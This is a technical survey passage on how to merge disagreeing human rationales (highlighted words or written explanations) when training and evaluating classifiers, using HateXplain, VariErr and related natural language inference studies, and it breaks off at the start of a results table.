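# Aggregating disagreeing human rationales when supervising AI systems

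## Human rationales and how they enter training

Most AI systems that classify images or text learn from examples that people, called annotators, have already given labels such as "nodule" or "hate speech". Some projects also ask annotators for the reason behind each label, called a rationale. For example, a radiologist outlines the lesion, a moderator highlights the offending words, or a rater writes why one chatbot answer is better than another. Researchers use rationales to influence which evidence a model relies on, which labels alone cannot do. Projects often give each item to several annotators, who may offer different rationales even when their labels match, so anyone training on rationales must decide how to handle the differences.

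*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. One post, reproduced in *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attacks people who favour illegal immigration and Islamic refugees as "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. In the table, 1 means that the annotator highlighted the word.

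| Word | Annotator 1 (hate speech) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| immigration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| islamic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| culture | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| refugees | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| idiot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| liberal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| progressives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| globalists | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody marked the other seven words. (The printed post ends in "global distances", apparently a garbled "globalists", which is counted here as one word.) Annotators 1 and 3 gave the same label but disagreed on whether to mark "liberal". Only Annotator 2 marked the insult "idiot", and the data don't show whether this is connected to that annotator's milder label.

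Each column of the table is a mask, a rationale with one number per word. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* describes the same format, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each token (a word or word piece into which software splits a text). A rationale on an image works the same way, with one number per pixel. Written reasons are harder to handle because two people can make the same point in different words, so the positions in their sentences don't correspond. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven text datasets with human rationales into one benchmark. One of these, a set of commonsense questions, came with both highlighted snippets and free-text explanations, but the benchmark kept only the highlights. Much of the research on learning from rationales has done the same, since masks are easy to compare and train on.

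### Training a model to match a rationale

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced highlighted rationales for text classification in 2007. According to DeYoung and colleagues, the early methods penalised a classifier whose parameters disagreed with the highlights. The modern version, explanation supervision, trains a model to match human rationales as well as labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) is a clear recent example built on BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

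1. The model reads the post and assigns a probability to each label. The label loss measures the error: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so 0.8 on the correct label costs 0.22 and 0.2 costs 1.61.
2. The researchers read an explanation off the model. BERT moves information between words by means of attention weights, non-negative numbers that set how much each word contributes to the representation of another position in the text. Eilertsen and colleagues take the weights that feed the position from which the classifier draws its verdict, and rescale them to sum to one over the post.
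3. They compute the distance between these weights and the human mask. This is the rationale loss.
4. They add the two losses and adjust the model's parameters to lower the sum.

For a post of n tokens, with attention weight aᵢ on token i and human mark rᵢ (0 or 1), the formulas are:

rationale loss = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

total loss = label loss + α × rationale loss

The weight α sets how heavily training penalizes a mismatch with the human rationale relative to a wrong label. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and Eilertsen and colleagues settle on α = 10. BERT has a separate set of attention weights for each "head" in each layer, and they supervise only the seventh head of the eighth layer. In their tests, results differed little across heads or across layers 6 to 11.

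For images, a saliency map can replace attention. It gives each pixel an importance score, commonly computed from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. As with attention, training compares the map with the expert's outline and adds the weighted distance between them to the loss.

Attention weights sum to one, but a mask with six marked words sums to six, so a rationale loss based on the squared distance between them can never reach zero. In a sixteen-word post with six marked words, the best possible attention puts 1/6 on each marked word and still has a loss of 0.26. Mathew and colleagues avoid the mismatch by converting the human marks into weights that also sum to one. Annotators mark nothing in a normal post, so Mathew and colleagues set a target that gives every word equal attention, while Eilertsen and colleagues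 switch off the rationale loss for those posts.

Newer work applies the same principle to other kinds of rationale. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) aligns attention with words that experts marked as morally significant in Brazilian Portuguese posts. *X-MuTeST* adds word-level rationales in Hindi and Telugu to those in English.

The rationale loss has a place for one mask only. The mark rᵢ carries an index for the word and none for the annotator, yet the post above has three masks. Showing the model all three in turn does not get around this. Take "idiot", which annotators 1, 2 and 3 marked 0, 1 and 0. If a is the model's attention to that word, the three squared distances add up to

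a² + (a − 1)² + a² = 3 × (a − 1/3)² + 2/3

The 2/3 at the end does not depend on the model, so training only minimizes the distance to 1/3, the average of the three marks. A developer who feeds in every mask separately is therefore training on the average, perhaps without meaning to. To train on something else, the developer must merge the masks by another rule or change the model to have a separate target for each annotator.

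An aggregation rule turns several rationales into one training target. Methods for handling disagreement fall into four families. Voting keeps a word or pixel if enough annotators marked it, which yields a hard rationale of zeros and ones. For this post, that rationale is identical to annotator 1's mask. Truth estimation assumes that one correct mask exists and infers it from the annotators' masks, together with each annotator's reliability. Soft training uses the share of annotators who marked each word as the target, giving a soft rationale in which "idiot" gets 1/3, "liberal" 2/3 and "immigration" 1. Separate modelling keeps one explanation per person, usually by using an annotator model, which is a statistical or neural description of how that person tends to mark. Soft training and separate modelling are disagreement-preserving methods because the model still learns from the variation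 between annotators.

### Measuring how good an explanation is

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which resemble what people would have marked, from faithful ones, which pick out what drove the model's prediction. An explanation can have one quality without the other. For instance, if a model highlights the slur in a post but bases its verdict on punctuation, its explanation is plausible but not faithful.

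Plausibility measures compare the set of words a model highlights with the set an annotator marked. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either. The Dice score, the usual choice in medical imaging, divides twice the number of shared words by the sum of the two set sizes. Suppose a model highlights "illegal", "immigration", "islamic" and "idiot" in the post above. Each annotator also marked three of these four words, but the model's scores against them differ because the annotators marked different numbers of words.

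| Compared with | Words the annotator marked | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Annotator 2 | 8 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

Disagreement affects evaluation as well as training. The same explanation's Dice score ranges from 0.50 to 0.67 depending on whose rationale is the reference.

Token F1 equals the Dice score. Precision is the fraction of the model's words that the annotator also marked (3/4 for annotator 1), recall is the fraction of the annotator's words that the model also marked (3/6), and F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.60. IoU F1 is coarser in the ERASER benchmark, which counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU with a human rationale exceeds 0.5, then computes F1 from the number of matches. The four words above would fail to match any of the three annotators. Muscato and colleagues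 define IoU F1 as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is algebraically the Dice score and has no threshold. IoU F1 scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

Those measures require a set of highlighted words, while attention gives every word a score. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is computed directly from the scores. Suppose five words have attention 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the annotator marked the first and third. As the cut-off falls, precision is 1 when the first word is included and 2/3 when the third is included. Each marked word accounts for half of the recall, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. A model that ranks every marked word above every unmarked one scores 1.

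Faithfulness measures need no human mask, because they compare the model's confidence on the full post with its confidence on part of it. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the tester deletes the highlighted words. If the model's confidence that a post is hate speech is 0.90 for the whole post and 0.40 for what is left, comprehensiveness is 0.50. A high value means that the highlighted words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the highlighted words. If confidence is then 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and a low value is better. Sufficiency is negative when the model's confidence is higher without the surrounding text. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring words, as many as people mark on average in that dataset. Muscato and colleagues also report soft versions, which fade each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it.

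Attention, the usual object of supervision for text, does better on plausibility than on faithfulness. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared it with LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (AUPRC 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME found words that mattered more to the prediction (comprehensiveness 0.187 against 0.129). Supervising attention can greatly increase plausibility. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100 on HateXplain, token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678 and IoU F1 from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification quality hardly changed. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Compared with the scores Mathew and colleagues had measured for BERT without rationale supervision, comprehensiveness at α = 10 was slightly worse (0.417 against 0.447) and sufficiency was better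 (−0.013 against 0.057). Eilertsen and colleagues merged the human masks by majority vote before training and scoring, so their plausibility scores measure how well the model reproduces the merged mask, not how well it would match any one annotator.

When annotators disagree on labels, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) can compare their whole label distribution with a model's. It averages the two distributions and takes the mean of each one's divergence from that average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The three annotators' labels for the opening post give a distribution of 2/3 hate speech and 1/3 offensive. A model that is certain of hate speech agrees with the majority and has a JSD of 0.19. One model that Muscato and colleagues trained on soft labels and rationales gave this post 0.3 for hate speech and 0.7 for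 offensive. This prediction counts as an error when measuring accuracy, but its JSD is 0.10, so by this measure it is closer to the annotators' distribution.

### HateXplain and HateBRXplain

Two hate speech datasets supply much of the evidence on disagreeing word-level rationales. One of them, HateXplain, contains 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab. Mathew and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and admitted 253 of the 621 people who took a pilot test. They used the majority label as each post's official label and excluded from their analysis the 919 posts whose three annotators each chose a different label.

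Mathew and colleagues collected rationales only for posts that a majority of annotators had called hateful or offensive. For each post, they asked two or three people to mark words that could justify the final label. They tried to return each post to the people who had labelled it but could not always do so. Some people may therefore have justified a label they never gave, which could account for part of the disagreement between masks. Annotators marked about 5.5 words per post on average, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 words.

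HateBRXplain (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) is smaller and more uniform. It has about 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese about Brazilian politicians, and two experts judged whether each one was offensive.

The usual measure of agreement in such data is Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the weight α in the loss), which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Muscato and colleagues report 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain, and 0.75 and 0.62 in HateBRXplain. Mathew and colleagues' own figure for the HateXplain labels is slightly higher, at 0.46. The higher rationale figure in HateXplain doesn't establish that annotators agree more about reasons than about labels, because the label figure covers all kinds of posts, while rationales exist only for posts that a majority had already flagged.

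Muscato and colleagues report an overlap (IoU) between annotators' masks of 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain. In the post about immigration, the two annotators who differ most have an IoU of 0.44, so agreement on this post is better than average for HateXplain.

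## Why annotators give different reasons

The masks in HateXplain overlap by only about a third, and the marks alone don't explain why. An annotator who leaves a word unmarked may have overlooked it, thought it irrelevant, or thought that the other marked words were enough. Written explanations are more informative. Much of the research that collects several of them per item concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which people read two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. There are three labels:

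- Entailment: given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true.
- Contradiction: given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely false.
- Neutral: the premise doesn't settle the matter.

If the premise is "A dog is running on a beach", then "An animal is outdoors" is an entailment, "The dog is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The dog is a stray" is neutral. Most of the sentences are mundane, but people often disagree about how to label them.

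### Four sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. They model the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the interpretation of the item that people share, and δᵢⱼ is how the annotator's interpretation differs from it. βⱼ is the item's ambiguity or difficulty, which affects everyone. ρᵢ is the annotator's consistent tendencies across items, and σᵢⱼₜ is a one-off mistake. The model describes labels, but rationales vary for the same reasons, and marking style is one of the tendencies in ρᵢ.

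Some disagreement comes from mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected labels and explanations for 500 NLI items from four annotators. The premise of one item is that people in Asia made little effort to convert the locals to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment and explained that both texts suggest "that the speaker does not understand". Neither text has a speaker, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected the explanation when they reviewed it later. A mistake like this is no evidence about the item, so a developer should correct or delete it. Adding annotators also helps, because people working independently rarely make the same mistake.

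Other items are ambiguous. In another VariErr premise, Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators chose entailment, and one of them also chose neutral because the head might be another man's. Adding annotators would only measure how popular each reading is, so it is better to rewrite the sentence or supply context. If the item has to stay as it is, the developer should keep both readings, since their average may fit neither.

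Ambiguous items are hard to detect automatically from their sentences. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether negation, quantifiers such as "most", and related features predict disagreement on 3,113 NLI items with 100 labels each. These features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between items.

Annotators differ in marking style, meaning how much they highlight. Sen, Samory and colleagues point out in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that some projects ask for every word that justifies the label, while others ask for just enough words. Given their example of a sexist sentence, "women are terrible drivers", a generous annotator might mark all four words and a sparing one only "terrible", even if both object to the same stereotype. With one generous annotator and two sparing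 ones, a majority vote would keep "terrible" and drop "women". Clearer instructions would prevent this. A developer can also correct for how much each person usually marks, but this takes many items because a single short mask is hard to interpret. Sen and colleagues treat "terrible" alone as a poor rationale because it misses the generalisation about women.

Finally, annotators may differ in their values or interpretations. In an invented example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which five annotators read about a dog playing with a football and judged the hypothesis that the dog is happy. Two chose entailment, reasoning that a playing dog is most likely happy, and three chose neutral because it is hard to tell whether a dog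 is happy. All five kept their labels when they later saw a photograph instead of the text. Deleting the minority answer here would discard a considered view, and there is no reason to expect that adding annotators would produce agreement. The developer can either keep the variation or decide openly whose interpretation the model should follow.

Asking the same annotators again helps distinguish the sources of disagreement, though few datasets include such repeats. Annotators usually don't repeat a slip, but they do repeat a reason that comes from how they interpret the item. If the item is ambiguous, all of them may waver. An annotator who marks generously will also do so on unrelated items.

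### Same label, different reason

When annotators choose the same label for different reasons, researchers call it within-label variation. To study this, *LiTEx* (2025) introduced a taxonomy that sorts explanations in natural language inference (NLI) into eight types. Six rely only on the premise and hypothesis, and the other two draw on world knowledge.

| Type | What the explanation relies on |
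|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change of sentence structure that preserves the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
| Pragmatic | What the wording implies or presupposes |
| Absence of mention | Information that is missing from the premise |
| Logical conflict | Logical constraints, such as two properties that exclude each other |
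| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs and typical causes |

The differences between categories can be subtle. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" is classed as semantic, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is classed as a logical conflict. Still, two people who independently sorted 201 explanations agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86.

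One trained annotator then sorted 3,108 explanations of 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a dataset with three explanations per item. On 61% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one type. The figure was higher for entailment (78%) than for contradiction (57%) or neutral (48%). The writers were justifying labels that others had already chosen, so their explanations varied even though the label was fixed.

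The same dataset includes the words annotators highlighted, but overlap between highlights is an imperfect measure of whether people agree on reasons. On one item, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, while the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Elsewhere, annotators highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

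*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the taxonomy to items on which annotators had also chosen their own labels. It used the 1,933 explanations in VariErr and 1,404 from LiveNLI, a set of 122 items each annotated by at least ten crowdworkers. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic.

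| Annotator | Label | Explanation, in brief | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | Nothing indicates whether the hunches were plausible | Absence of mention |
| B | Contradiction | Someone writing on a topic probably knows enough to have informed opinions | Inferential knowledge |
| C | Contradiction | The author gave supporting evidence, so the hunches were probably realistic | Inferential knowledge |
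| D | Contradiction | Nobody stated that the hunches were unrealistic | Absence of mention |

These four people supply every combination of same or different label with same or different type of reason:

| | Same type of reason | Different type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | B and C | C and D |
| **Different label** | A and D | A and B |

A and D noticed the same gap in the premise but drew different conclusions. A is right by the usual definitions, under which missing information makes an item neutral. D may have made a mistake, or may think that a claim without support counts as false. Clearer label definitions could resolve their disagreement without changing how either person understands the sentences.

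To see how common such cases are, Hong and colleagues compared four annotators from each dataset in pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that used the same type of reasoning.

| Split of the four labels | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Agreement on reasons falls as labels diverge in VariErr, but hardly changes in LiveNLI. The figures also give a minimum for how many pairs of annotators disagree on the label but use the same type of reasoning. When four annotators split two against two, two of the six pairs share a label and four don't. In LiveNLI, an average of 3.6 of the six pairs (0.60 × 6) used the same type of reasoning. Even if both same-label pairs always did, an average of 1.6 of the four different-label pairs must have too, which is 40%.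 The same calculation gives a minimum of 34% for VariErr.

The types of reasoning are broad, though. B relied on the author's expertise and C on the author's evidence, yet both explanations count as inferential knowledge. Because explanations of the same type can give different reasons, these percentages overstate how often people who disagree on the label share a reason.

Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who share a type of reasoning tend to agree on the label, while annotators who share a label agree less on the type. They conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. The categories probably account for part of this asymmetry. For example, most explanations based on absence of mention lead to the neutral label, while each label can rest on several types of reasoning. Individual annotators also favour different types of reasoning.

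### The same people with a text and an image

Comparisons between people mix differences in reasoning with differences in writing style and use of labels. Riedler and colleagues instead compared each annotator's own responses to two versions of the same item. They took 225 NLI items whose premises were captions of photographs, all originally labelled neutral. Five annotators from a pool of 21 judged each item, first with the caption as the premise and later with the photograph. Each time, the annotators chose a label, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

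Photographs did not clearly reduce disagreement compared with captions, even though they show details that captions omit. Disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. All five annotators answered "neutral" when the premise was "A man, a gun, and a dog" and the hypothesis was that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. Most annotators were sure of their answers even when they disagreed. On items with a three-to-two split, average confidence was 4.67 for captions and 4.76 for photographs.

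The researchers then examined the 170 items on which the amount or make-up of the disagreement had changed. Each item had a pair of explanations from each of its five annotators, making 850 pairs in total. One researcher judged whether the reason had stayed the same in each pair. A second independently judged 101 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 89% of them (kappa 0.74).

| | Same reason | Different reason |
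|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too brief or generic to classify. In one of the 157 pairs where the label stayed the same but the reason changed, the annotator chose contradiction both times. The reason given with the caption was that the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, while the reason given with the photograph was that her parents weren't there.

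Among classified pairs with an unchanged label, 40% had a different reason (157 of 391). Only 3% of the pairs with a changed label kept the same reason (14 of 428). That 3% is far below the minimum of 34% to 40% calculated above, but the studies measured different things. Riedler and colleagues looked for the same underlying consideration, not just the same type of reasoning, and compared one person's answers across two kinds of evidence.

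The 414 pairs in which both label and reason changed don't show how often this typically happens, because the researchers selected items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted. No one judged the same caption twice, so the study also can't rule out that some of the 157 annotators would have given a new reason on a second reading even without a photograph.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

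Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to find out which disagreements are mistakes. They worked in two rounds.

1. Four annotators labelled the 500 items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments.

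A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it endorsed their own explanation in the second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a peer check, in which an explanation passes if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

| | Before review | Endorsed by its author | Endorsed by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (89%) | 1,601 (83%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
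| Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Many items kept more than one label after review, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement. The rise in agreement is less informative than it looks, particularly for the peer check, which raises agreement by removing answers that other annotators reject.

By the strict definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also give much higher figures, 37.6% of items (188) by self-judgment and 51.6% by peer judgment. The 129 errors could affect at most 129 items, so the 37.6% presumably counts every item with at least one explanation that its own author failed to endorse. These figures don't apply to ordinary data because, as Choi notes, the items come from a collection built from cases on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

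Annotators and their peers sometimes disagree about whether an explanation is valid. One premise is that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction because the context gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of the three peers accepted it. The label is therefore an error under the self-judgment rule but valid under the peer rule. The reverse happened with a premise about students who can "savor" the sadness of human misery. One annotator stood by the explanation that savouring implies delight, but two of the three peers disagreed.

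Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr judgments and found that whether people later rejected their own explanations depended far more on the person than on the item. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations. An annotator one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21%, and one who is one standard deviation less self-critical rejects about 2%. A self-critical person's work will therefore seem to contain more errors than that of an equally careful person who rarely has second thoughts. Judges also differed in how strict they were with explanations in general.

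Ambiguous items make the problem worse. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on these items than on others, but the odds that annotators rejected their own explanation were about a third lower. (The first figure may be inflated because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity partly from the annotations.) An annotator who settled on one reading may find it convincing again a month later. Self-review can catch careless slips but not misunderstandings the annotator still has.

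Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model of several individual truths better than a model of one shared truth. Their evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four annotators on one task. They acknowledge that some pairs of annotators may consistently accept each other's explanations because they share a shortcut or the same training, rather than a legitimate alternative interpretation.

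*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the human annotators with language models that wrote explanations for the VariErr items and then scored those explanations. Removing the labels that the models flagged as errors improved later training more than removing the labels that people had flagged in their own work. The study measured improvement by how well the trained model predicted the spread of human labels, so the result doesn't prove that the language models were right about individual items. It does suggest that annotators' reviews of their own labels are not the best guide to which labels harm training.

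### Rules that look only at labels

Evidence from NLI is against using labels to decide how to handle several rationales for an item, whether by treating unanimous items as settled or by merging rationales only from annotators in the majority. When all four LiveNLI annotators agreed on the label, 38% of the pairs still used different types of reasoning, compared with 46% when the labels were most divided. On the item about hunches, keeping only the majority would remove A's explanation, which is nearly the same as D's, and merge D's with two that have little in common with it. Raters who prefer the same chatbot response may likewise have different reasons.

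Any rule for merging rationales therefore has to compare the rationales themselves. Comparing highlighted words may still not be enough, as the sweatshirt example shows. Collecting written explanations for a sample of items would let the developer check how often annotators make similar highlights for different reasons.

Labels are more useful for finding mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error, and scored the rankings against the annotators' second-round verdicts. A random order had an average precision of 14.7%. Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them raised this to 40.8%, and ranking them by the average number of peers who accepted each explanation did only slightly better, at 42.2%. The best method combined the label counts with a small language model's confidence during training, and reached 50.4% without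 using explanations. Even then, many rare labels near the top of the ranking were legitimate, so someone should read the explanations before deleting a label.

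## Voting on each word or pixel

Voting rules differ in how many annotators must mark a word or pixel for it to be kept. The union keeps everything that at least one annotator marked, the intersection keeps only what all annotators marked, and majority vote keeps what more than half marked. Tsukamoto and Li (2026), in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, give an example with three annotators and a six-word text.

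| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the HateXplain post about immigration, the union has nine words, the majority mask has six, and the intersection has four ("immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists"). The insult "idiot" appears only in the union.

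The intersection can easily be empty. If annotator 1 had marked only word 1, annotators 1 and 3 would share no words, and the intersection would be all zeros. An empty mask gives the model nothing to match, so Eilertsen and colleagues train on such a post using only its label, as they do for normal posts.

A majority vote can also leave a comment with no text marked. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) describes a collection of toxic comments in which a majority vote decided which stretches of text were toxic. In this collection, 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments have no marked text. Some of these comments may be toxic without containing any particular toxic word. In others, the annotators may have picked different words.

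Even so, majority vote is a common default. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, used it to merge the words three people highlighted as evidence of a person's occupation in each of 100 short biographies. They then cut each model explanation to the same number of words as the merged human one, so the voting rule also determined how long the model's explanations could be. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked three annotators which words of a prompt were missing or misrepresented in an AI-generated image, and took the majority vote. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a contest to find false statements in language models' answers. The contest used two rules, giving a passage a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a "soft" label if at least one did.

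### How many votes to require

A merged mask can contain a word that doesn't belong (a false mark) or leave out a word that does (a miss). The number of votes a word should need depends on which error is worse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for such yes-or-no decisions. In one of his examples, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much.

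We can apply the rule to rationales by comparing the merged mask with a randomly chosen annotator's mask on a word that a share s of the annotators marked.

- If the merged mask includes the word, it disagrees with that annotator with probability 1 − s. The expected cost is (1 − s) × false-mark cost.
- If the merged mask omits the word, it disagrees with probability s. The expected cost is s × miss cost.

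Including the word is cheaper when (1 − s) × false-mark cost < s × miss cost. Rearranging gives

s > false-mark cost / (false-mark cost + miss cost)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is majority vote. If a miss is three times as bad as a false mark, the threshold falls to 1/4, so one vote out of three is enough and the best rule is the union. If a false mark is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 3/4, so all three votes are needed and the best rule is the intersection.

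With n annotators, the union is the best rule only if a miss is at least n − 1 times as bad as a false mark. The intersection is best only if a false mark is at least n − 1 times as bad as a miss. With three annotators, that factor is two, which is plausible. With ten, it is nine, and a developer should have a good reason for assuming that.

If wrongly including a word is as bad as wrongly omitting it, a word that only one of two annotators marked falls exactly on the threshold, and neither choice is better. Such ties matter in HateXplain because some posts have only two rationales. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the available annotators marked it, which for those posts gives the union. A developer who required more than half would get the intersection. Both could reasonably call their method majority vote, so a paper needs to state how it breaks ties.

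How much a false or missed mark matters depends on what the model is for. If false marks teach a moderation model to rely on the names of ethnic or religious groups, it may flag harmless posts that mention those groups. A developer worried about this could require more votes to mark a group name than to mark an insult, since an error can matter more in some cases than in others, as Elkan notes. If the vote misses a relevant word, training pushes the model's attention away from it.

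The derivation gives every annotator equal weight, though a developer could weight them by reliability. It also assumes that the total penalty for errors is the sum of the penalties for each word, which fails when words make sense only together.

Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and considering how much each kind of error matters only when acting on its probability estimates. The equivalent for rationales is to store every annotator's mask and apply a threshold only when a task requires a yes-or-no answer. Nobody can recover the original votes from a merged mask, so a dataset with only merged masks commits every later user to one weighting of those errors.

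### Adding annotators changes the union and the intersection

Suppose each annotator independently marks a given word with probability p. With n annotators, the word is in the union with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and in the intersection with probability pⁿ. The table compares a doubtful word (p = 0.3) with an obvious one (p = 0.9).

| Chance that the merged mask includes the word | p = 0.3, three annotators | p = 0.3, ten annotators | p = 0.9, three annotators | p = 0.9, ten annotators |
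|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Majority vote | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| Intersection | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

With more annotators, a majority vote is more likely to keep obvious words and drop doubtful ones. The union, however, includes more doubtful words as annotators are added. If each annotator had a probability p = 0.3 of marking each word in a twenty-word post, the union would contain about 13 words with three annotators and 19 with ten. The intersection loses even obvious words, because a word is removed if any one annotator misses it. Real annotators tend to notice the same words, so in practice the union grows and the intersection shrinks more slowly.

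Union masks from projects with different numbers of annotators aren't comparable, and the problem can arise even within one dataset. In HateXplain, a word that each annotator has a 0.3 probability of marking enters the union with probability 0.51 if two people marked the post and 0.66 if three did. Setting the threshold as a share of annotators, such as one third, avoids most of this problem.

### What the rule does to the trained model

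Tsukamoto and Li tested how the choice of rule affects BERT on HateXplain. They split the 19,229 posts with a majority label into 15,383 for training, 1,922 for validation and 1,924 for testing. Every run used the same labels and split, and only the rationale target changed. They gave the rationale loss a weight of 100 and trained for five epochs (passes through the training data).

Four of the five targets were the union, the intersection, the majority mask and the average of the three masks. The fifth was their own method, SampleOneAgg, which they adapted from a machine translation technique that picks one of several reference translations in each epoch. SampleOneAgg prepares the union, intersection and majority masks for every post, then picks one at random each time the model trains on that post. It is meant to expose the model to the variety in the rationales without relying on a single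 aggregation rule.

| Target | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
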